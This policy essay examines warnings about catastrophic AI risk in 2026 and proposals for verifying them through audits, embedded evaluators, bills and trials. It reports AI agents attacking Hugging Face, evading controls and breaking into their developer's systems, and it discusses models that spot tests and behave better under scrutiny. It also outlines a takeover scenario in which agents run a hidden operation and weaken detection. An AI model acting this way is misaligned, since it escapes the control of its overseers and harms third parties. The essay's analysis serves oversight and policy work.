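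This account is much easier to trust than a company's description of its own model. Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They took no payment from OpenAI and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. But they had only six days on OpenAI's premises, and the company could remove non-public information from their report. They say the report discloses any other removal that was important to their conclusions. They did not examine earlier incidents during training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, or the company's plans to prevent a repeat.

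In a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating that researchers had seen six months earlier. Nobody can measure the distance to a takeover, so the percentage only conveys how alarmed she was. More usefully, she described how a takeover might happen. Agents could set up a hidden operation inside an AI company, weaken the systems meant to detect it, and draw in more capable models as the company builds them. As the company handed over more of its work, the agents would gain control of the company and could then seize power from governments that depended on its systems. Cotra expected agents to be capable of the first step within about six months.

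One reader of her essay offered a less frightening interpretation, suggesting that the agents did not want to rebel and were simply trying very hard to complete their tasks. But an agent that is only trying to finish its task can do as much damage to a hospital's computers as one that means harm. Other readers asked why OpenAI had not tested the agents on machines with no internet access. Better isolation would probably have prevented this attack. Within weeks, however, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three other organisations during tests, after a configuration error gave them internet access, according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). Meta reported a similar case in August. Three leading developers had failed to contain their models in one summer, so it would be optimistic to rely on all of them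 to contain future models.

### What the warners said in September

More than 1,300 employees of AI companies had already signed an open letter in July. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" the automation of AI research, according to a passage quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Sanger and Volz, in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*, summarised the letter as a call for the industry to slow down, which is a stronger demand than the one in the quoted passage.

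On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, stresses that Coxon considered the companies' safety work inadequate rather than fake. Coxon thought that researchers who understood the danger carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He suggested a temporary ban on making models more capable.

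Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems act as humans intend, replied the next day that Coxon was right. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, putting the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for controlling a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* notes that the estimate was his own, not the company's, and that he later said the risk from today's models was low.

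On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a global slowdown. He warned that, without more work on safeguards, a swarm of AI agents could be capable of seizing control of the internet within six to twelve months, according to ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). Altman and Elon Musk, who run rival AI companies, supported him.

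These warnings, and Cotra's from August, differ greatly in how soon anyone can check them:

| Warner | What could happen | By when |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Agents will probably be capable of running a hidden operation inside an AI company | About the end of February 2027 |
| Amodei | A swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet, without better safeguards | March to September 2027 |
| Coxon | AI "could kill us all", in the view of the people building it | The end of the decade |
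| Hubinger | A chance of more than 10% that AI kills everyone | September 2036 |

Hubinger gave a number and a date, which most people who issue warnings do not, but the outcome can hardly count against him. If the deaths he warned of have not happened by 2036, a listener who started out evenly split between his 10% and no risk at all should still give his estimate a probability of 47%. If his estimate was too low, there may be no survivors to point that out. His credibility therefore has to rest on claims that people can check sooner, such as whether Anthropic has a plan. Amodei's warning can be checked much earlier, but he could explain away a failure, as he could with his 2023 forecast about biological weapons. If humans still control the internet in late 2027, he can say that companies improved their safeguards, and someone will have to find out whether they did.

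### Why people dismissed or believed them

Few of the officials who dismissed these warnings seem to have done so because earlier ones had failed. On 10 September, two days before Amodei's essay, a reporter asked Trump whether he had any concerns about AI causing human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he said, and added that he was worried about what would happen if America did not "win AI". According to Sanger and Volz, his answer was about China, and Sacks and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, questioned the motives behind the warnings. Sacks, who by then had left his job as AI adviser, told Fox News that Coxon's warning was part of a coordinated media operation "designed to scare the public" into accepting heavy regulation. Huang blamed the cybersecurity industry for the new fears.

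The suspicion of a commercial motive, also raised over Mythos, fits Coxon badly because he was leaving the industry. SDP Noticias' *Jacob Coxon renuncia a Anthropic y deja la industria* (2026) said the resignation could damage investors' confidence before Anthropic's planned share sale and lower the company's value. Hubinger's admission that his employer had no plan was also unlikely to help the company commercially. The suspicion fits Amodei and Altman better, since a general slowdown could protect companies that are already ahead. But Kommersant's *Politico* reports that Altman cited safety concerns when he said OpenAI would not sell shares in 2026. Delaying a share sale is a more convincing sign of sincerity than an essay, though OpenAI may have had other reasons to wait. Huang has a commercial interest in opposing a slowdown, which would leave the chips he sells idle.

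Rivalry with China raises a different kind of objection, because a person can believe the whole warning and still think an American pause would achieve nothing. Under the cost-loss rule, if pausing alone would prevent only a fifth of the danger, because Chinese companies would go on to build the same systems, the danger has to be five times as likely to justify a pause. The same reasoning makes an agreement with China more valuable. Trump was due to receive Xi Jinping in Washington less than two weeks later, but when he mentioned the visit he talked about the state dinner.

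Marcus suggests that people who warned about AI may have helped create this obstacle. In his view, years of talk about imminent, all-powerful AI gave the companies free publicity and persuaded the White House that AI was vital to national survival. He also fears a "boy-who-cried wolf situation" when true AGI arrives. Trump's answer fits the first worry better, since he had plainly accepted that AI would be powerful. But governments also had commercial and military reasons to want the technology, so it is hard to say how much the warnings contributed.

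Another common complaint is that nobody explains how AI would kill everyone. That is a fair criticism of Hubinger's post, which gave a probability without a mechanism. It applies less to Amodei, who described agents building a lasting network of hijacked computers and causing perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Cotra added to her explanation after readers asked how a takeover could happen. A detailed scenario is easier to check and prepare for, but it isn't necessarily more likely, because the AI has to succeed at each added step.

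The incident at Hugging Face was the best reason to believe the warnings. Three outsiders had examined the records, and OpenAI had called the attack a warning shot. The incident proved that agents could cooperate, evade controls and attack a third party without instructions, but not that they would ever kill anyone. Hubinger's 10% estimate depends mostly on what he expects of models that do not exist yet.

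Coxon and Hubinger had also seen unreleased work. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written days earlier that the company's internal results made him more confident that progress could continue until AI improves itself. This knowledge makes insiders worth listening to, but outsiders cannot check it, and people who build AI may overestimate its power for the same reason they chose to work on it. Anthropic had also weakened its position a week before Hubinger's post. CBS News reports that the company had not shared its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.1, with security bodies outside the United States, including Britain's AI Security Institute. A company whose staff warn about human extinction should want the best-known government testers to examine its models.

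Sacks had responded differently in April, when he accused Anthropic of scare tactics but said the world had to take its warning about Mythos seriously. Anthropic had the same reputation in September, but the April warning was about software flaws that people could find and repair, and the precautions required little sacrifice. The September warnings were about future systems, and some of the people who gave them wanted the whole industry to slow down.

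### Public belief and government action

The public took the danger more seriously than the president did. The polling company Public First questioned 2,064 American adults for Politico from 13 to 15 September, just after Amodei's essay. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* gives the headline result, but that 63% includes people who saw only a moderate risk. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) gives the details, and sorts people into right and left by how they voted in the 2024 presidential election:

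| View | Everyone | Right | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| Significant risk | 20% | 17% | 26% |
| Moderate risk | 26% | 27% | 29% |
| Pause development of more advanced AI | 48% | 44% | 58% |
| Continue development | 31% | 40% | 28% |

On the right, 61% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, so most voters on the president's own side did not share his lack of concern. The public was still willing to believe in the danger after the supposed failure of the doomers' forecasts in 2025. The poll was taken only once, so it cannot show whether the September warnings changed anyone's mind.

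CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a poll of 2,051 adults taken from 16 to 18 September. Most worried that AI models would harm people by acting on their own, and an even larger share worried that people would use AI to harm others. They wanted AI development to slow down, but very few wanted to stop it completely, and most thought America had to develop AI faster than China. Those wishes are hard to satisfy together, and politicians could claim public support for either slowing AI down or beating China.

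Some people in government shared the fear before Coxon or Hubinger said anything. On 2 September, DiMolfetta (2026), in *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance*, reported a survey in which dozens of current and former officials put the chance of humans losing control of AI at 10% or more. Nearly half the respondents worked or had worked for the Defense Department. This count does not show what share of all officials agree, and losing control need not mean extinction.

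Sanger and Volz offer a better explanation for the lack of action. Former officials told them that some people in the administration wanted to do more about AI safety but were afraid to cross Trump. Michael Garcia, who left the government's cybersecurity agency in June, said technology executives would call the president to complain about a possible new policy, which would then be changed or dropped. Officials who are afraid to cross the president can fully believe a warning and still not act on it.

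The administration's one precaution before the break-in was an order Trump signed early in the summer, which let developers submit new models to the government for a voluntary 30-day safety review. The review did not cover models whose weights anyone can download. Sanger and Volz contrast this light approach with Vice President Dick Cheney's "1 percent doctrine" after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which held that even a remote chance of terrorists getting a nuclear weapon required action. Cheney is an awkward example because he served in the administration that invaded Iraq over weapons that did not exist. A small chance of disaster can justify inspections or safety tests much more easily than a war.

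Coxon's resignation led Democrats and some Republicans in Congress to propose investigations, but none of the main bills to regulate frontier AI had become law by 4 December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. Specialists were still concerned. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop frontier development. The firmest official response was California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November. It alleged that inadequate safeguards had made the attack on Hugging Face foreseeable, the Los Angeles Times reported. The state could sue without deciding whether Hubinger's 10% estimate was right, because its case concerned an attack that had already happened.

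Companies that wanted to slow down could not easily do so together without the government's help. Kommersant points out that if OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed to slow their work, they might break American competition law.

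## Ways to let outsiders check a warning

An agreement to slow down would hold only if each company could confirm that the others were complying. Warnings are also hard to verify, because the company giving one knows far more about its model than the people who must decide how to respond. Miles Brundage, who disputed OpenAI's later account of GPT-2, has founded AVERI, an institute that promotes outside audits. He and more than 30 other researchers proposed four levels of assurance for these audits, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. The first roughly matches current practice, in which outsiders run a limited number of tests with restricted access to the model. The fourth would be reliable enough to support a treaty between countries.

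### Government testers

The American and British governments published their first joint test of an AI model in November 2024. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that the model, an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did worse than human experts on biology questions and completed 36% of apprentice-level hacking tasks. The testers also got it to give answers that its safeguards should have blocked.

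Taxpayers fund these testers, so they lose no income by publishing a result that a developer dislikes. But they can lose access to its models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* notes that companies grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic had not shared Mythos 5.1 with Britain's AI Security Institute by early September.

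The US government tests AI models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let CAISI test their models before release, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have since agreed to the same, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. The voluntary review that Trump ordered in June 2026 lasts up to 30 days, down from 90 in a draft. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* adds that the National Security Agency will use a classified benchmark to decide which models qualify.

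A model review without legal force can still matter if it ends in a public report. The British test of Mythos had no legal force, but ministers and a regulator cited it within days. While the White House was still considering model reviews, Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* objected that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight. That objection is fair when the review stays secret, because then nobody outside the government can act on it either.

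Governments are not always neutral. The Pentagon and Anthropic were fighting in court when Trump signed his order. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* describes a standoff over whether one of Anthropic's products was too dangerous to sell. The government cited national security. Anthropic replied that rival models could do the same thing and that officials had shown almost none of their evidence. Here the government gave the warning, the company asked for proof, and no independent party could settle the dispute.

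### Evaluators inside the companies

Testing a finished model can show what it can do, but not whether the company built it as carefully as it claims. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, therefore proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators continuous access, much like an employee's. They would examine how the company trains its models, check whether it keeps its safety commitments, and report incidents. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. He says they could check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts" (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

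By 15 October, six METR employees had office space, company hardware and access to internal systems at Anthropic, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic fears the architecture could leak because evaluators may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

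METR has a right to publish its findings, which Anthropic cannot veto, but it has no power to hold back a model. Anthropic can remove sensitive details. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that Amodei promised the company would not remove findings merely because they were unfavourable. If METR thinks Anthropic has removed too much, it can say so publicly without revealing the missing text.

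SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, has weaker rights because it needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Outsiders can see very little of the evidence about weapons, so this is where they most need an independent opinion. They will learn less from a favourable review than they should, because they will know that Anthropic could have blocked an unfavourable one. But Anthropic has announced the review, so it would at least look suspicious if the review never appeared.

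METR has already shown that it will publish findings that are awkward for Anthropic. In November, after an 11-week study separate from the new arrangement, it estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic's chief executive had just called for a slowdown, and the company was about to sell shares. But Anthropic's cuts kept METR from giving more detailed estimates, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the company had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check, in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the missing details could have helped other companies speed up. Readers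 who do not trust Anthropic can now rely on METR instead, but they still have to take its findings partly on trust.

Evaluators also depend on what employees are willing to tell them. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whoever is right, the dismissals may make other employees more careful about what they say. This is a good argument for METR's request that companies allow private interviews with staff.

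### Who chooses and pays the auditor

According to the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Quảng Ninh, Conrad Stosz, a former leader of CAISI, objects that the companies want to write the audit criteria and pick the auditors themselves. He says they are not asking for more government oversight.

The companies' public proposals do not entirely fit this description. In June OpenAI called for the law to require CAISI testing of the most powerful models before release. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic's proposals that month included evaluators with no financial ties to the developer, and a system for rating and assigning evaluators so that companies can't shop for a lenient one. In November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, again asked for legislation covering auditing and embedded evaluators.

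Stosz's account better fits what companies have set up. Anthropic chose METR and SecureBio, and it pays the consultancy Accenture directly for similar work. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page agreement of 29 September in which six companies volunteered for audits and outside evaluation. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they have since agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year. Stosz's side of the argument worries about companies hiring their own auditors.

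Suppose an honest auditor has an 80% chance of recognising a dangerous model. If a company must use the auditor it is assigned, its dangerous model has a 20% chance of passing. If the company can privately consult three honest auditors and publish only the most favourable result, that chance rises to 49%, assuming the auditors' mistakes are unrelated.

Corruption would make audits less reliable. Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, says that before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to grade their packages of loans and switched to a more compliant agency if they disliked the grade. The penalties for bad auditing can also be trivial. Accountants for FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, paid a fine of $745,000.

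An evaluator that takes no fee from AI companies can still depend on them. METR is funded by donations and by August had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, but it relies on companies for the access and computing credits its work requires. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) quotes the California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who says evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". The article also describes the main remedies. Companies and governments could pay into a common fund, an idea that Anthropic supports. More than 200 researchers and evaluators want companies to admit several groups, each with the same access as the company's own safety staff. A developer would then find it harder to punish one group for a finding that the others could confirm.

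The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead, so that the insurer loses its own money if it underestimates a danger. That should work well for frequent, moderate losses such as data breaches. It is less convincing for catastrophes, because insurers have no past cases to base prices on and the damage could exceed everything they own.

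In September Governor Newsom of California signed one law that sets standards for auditors and another that creates a public registry. He also asked a group of experts whether the state should make companies accept embedded evaluators. But Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology expects organisations to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy the law.

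### How sure a government must be

Once a checker finds a danger, someone must decide whether the finding justifies stopping the model. The main proposals before the US Congress, and a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating there, handle this decision differently. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them, and WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the July version of the FRONTIER Act. The terms of Anthropic's bill come from The Next Web, which reported on it after Politico published the leaked text in October.

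| Proposal | Who tests | What can stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July | Independent organisations with a government licence | The commerce secretary, if a company's actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations | The government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Every advanced model needs approval before release |
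| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | The commerce secretary, if a model seems unacceptably dangerous |
| Anthropic's leaked bill | Evaluators who need no licence | The government, if it shows a court an imminent catastrophic risk |

Each of these standards reduces false alarms but increases missed threats. The earlier example of overlapping bell curves roughly illustrates this tradeoff. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 models are dangerous, that the peaks of the curves are again 1.8 standard deviations apart, and that the government blocks a model once the evidence makes danger likely enough.

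| Probability of danger needed to block a model | Dangerous models blocked, of 100 | Harmless models blocked, of 900 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82 | 166 |
| 50% | 37 | 15 |
| 90% | 6 | Fewer than 1 |

A government that had to be 90% sure a model was dangerous before blocking it would almost never block a harmless one, but it would let through 94 of the 100 dangerous ones. "Imminent catastrophic risk" doesn't specify a probability, and a judge might accept a fairly small chance of an enormous disaster. If judges required near certainty, Anthropic's bill would belong in the bottom row. The MONITOR Act belongs nearer the top, because a licensing system keeps a model off the market until somebody approves it.

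The word "imminent" creates a separate problem. It plainly covers a flaw that lets anyone crash a hospital's computers tonight, but however good the evidence, it might not cover a model that could help a beginner grow a virus over several months until somebody had started growing one.

Requiring a court's agreement is more defensible than the standard the court would apply. A judge can examine secret evidence in private, and such a hearing could have settled whether the government's case against Anthropic's product was sound. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considers the leaked bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he concludes that it was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Anthropic has said it will rewrite that part. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee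 this Summer*, the draft package that the FRONTIER Act came from would also have overridden, for three years, state rules on how developers build models. None of the three proposals that Hashim and colleagues compare would override stronger state laws.

Different kinds of orders should probably require different standards of evidence. Suppose a model might cause a $1 trillion catastrophe that holding it back would prevent. Under the cost-loss rule, a 30-day delay that costs $1 billion is justified if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.1%, while a ban that costs $100 billion is justified only above 10%. A law could let officials order a short delay on modest evidence and require them to go to court for anything longer.

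Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve. But apart from the emergency power to halt a model, most of it would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in January 2027, those parts would start in July 2028, long after the date by which Amodei fears agents could seize the internet.

### Duties to report

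Some laws already require AI companies to disclose safety information. California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable models to assess their risks and report serious incidents without undue delay. An accompanying voluntary code allows between two and 15 days, depending on the harm.

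Companies write these reports themselves, so the duties do not provide independent verification. They do make it riskier for a company to stay silent, and over several years they should create a record that people can compare with the company's warnings. Their usefulness depends heavily on what counts as an incident. Most of the categories in SB 53 involve death, injury or an actual catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody, so it might have qualified only under a clause about models that deceive their developers to escape control.

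### Regular trials with beginners

Rules that require companies to report incidents apply only after something has gone wrong, and question-and-answer tests no longer separate harmless models from dangerous ones well. Luca Righetti, who helped run Active Site's laboratory trial, therefore argues in his post for METR that researchers should run about two such trials a year. He accepts that nobody can run a trial for every model, because a company usually has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Quick tests would cover the releases in between, and the trials would show how far to trust those tests.

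Staff for trials like Active Site's are scarcer than money. The trial occupied four people for more than a year. It cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, which are both sets of biology questions. The commitments that METR raised in six months would pay for two such trials a year for 18 years. Righetti suggests that companies could pool their contributions, or that government institutes could run the trials.

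The results would still arrive late. If a trial takes two months and the analysis another five, roughly as they did the first time, the results for a model released just after one trial begins could take 13 months to arrive. Righetti concedes that this delay is tolerable only if a company can tighten its safeguards afterwards and misuse is unlikely in the meantime. A developer cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them, so for those models the trial would have to come before the release.

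Testing several companies' models together, as Active Site did, costs less than testing each one separately, but it makes it harder to tell which model was responsible for a result. If a future group does much better with AI, each company can blame the others' models unless the researchers can trace the advice that helped to a particular model.

### Forecasts and thresholds fixed in advance

A trial is more persuasive if people state their predictions and commit to a response beforehand. Without the survey of forecasters before Active Site's trial, for example, anyone could have claimed afterwards to have expected a null result. Righetti also wants companies to think in advance about which results would trigger stronger safeguards. His example is an uplift of 15 percentage points, whose implications people would now understand better because the first trial established how well beginners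 do without AI.

A lower trigger makes a company more likely to act on a real uplift, but also more likely to act when there is none. Suppose AI raises the completion rate by 15 points, and researchers repeat the trial with the same number of people. A company that has promised to act on a measured uplift of 15 points or more will do so only about half the time, because chance is as likely to push the measured figure below the true one as above it. If the trigger were five points, the company would fail to act only about 3% of the time, but it would also act about one time in eight on a model that gave beginners no help.

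Sceptics reply that companies revise their thresholds once these become inconvenient. Anthropic sets its thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin that Mowshowitz discusses, the policy's third version dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. Amodei's November essay still says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but that promise doesn't specify a test result that would oblige the company to act.

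Some revisions are reasonable, since a threshold set in 2023 may rest on a test that every model now passes. Outsiders can more easily tell these from excuses if the company explains the change, makes it before seeing a new model's results, and publishes how the model scores against both the old and new thresholds.

### Secret results and models that recognise tests

An evaluator who finds that a model gives real help with a biological weapon cannot publish the proof, because it would also help people build one. Outsiders may learn only the verdict and a general account of the method. Publishing a cryptographic hash of the full result, as Anthropic did for software flaws, would at least stop the evaluator from changing the result later without being noticed. Having several groups with different leanings examine the secret evidence would be a stronger check, for the same reason that Julian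 Lewis wanted both sides of the intelligence committee to see the material on Syria. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* implies that rival companies also need to be close to being able to check the evidence themselves.

Tests may be less reliable when a model knows it is being tested, because it can behave better than it otherwise would. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had worked out that a scorer would probably read their transcripts. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 models are dangerous, and a test catches 80 of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the harmless ones. A model that passes has a 2.3% chance of being dangerous. If half of the 80 recognise the test and behave well enough to pass, that chance rises to 6.6%. A flag remains fairly strong evidence, since the chance that a flagged model is dangerous falls only from 64% to 47%. Embedded evaluators could reduce the problem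 by reading records of a model's ordinary work, where it has less reason to suspect a test.

Even good checks take time, and the danger may grow while people wait. The *International AI Safety Report*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this the evidence dilemma. Governments that act early on weak evidence may adopt unnecessary or ineffective measures, but waiting for strong evidence may leave them too late to protect anyone. The dilemma is milder for precautions that a government can reverse, such as a short delay while evaluators finish their work. It is most severe when a developer is about to publish a model's weights, because publication can't be undone.
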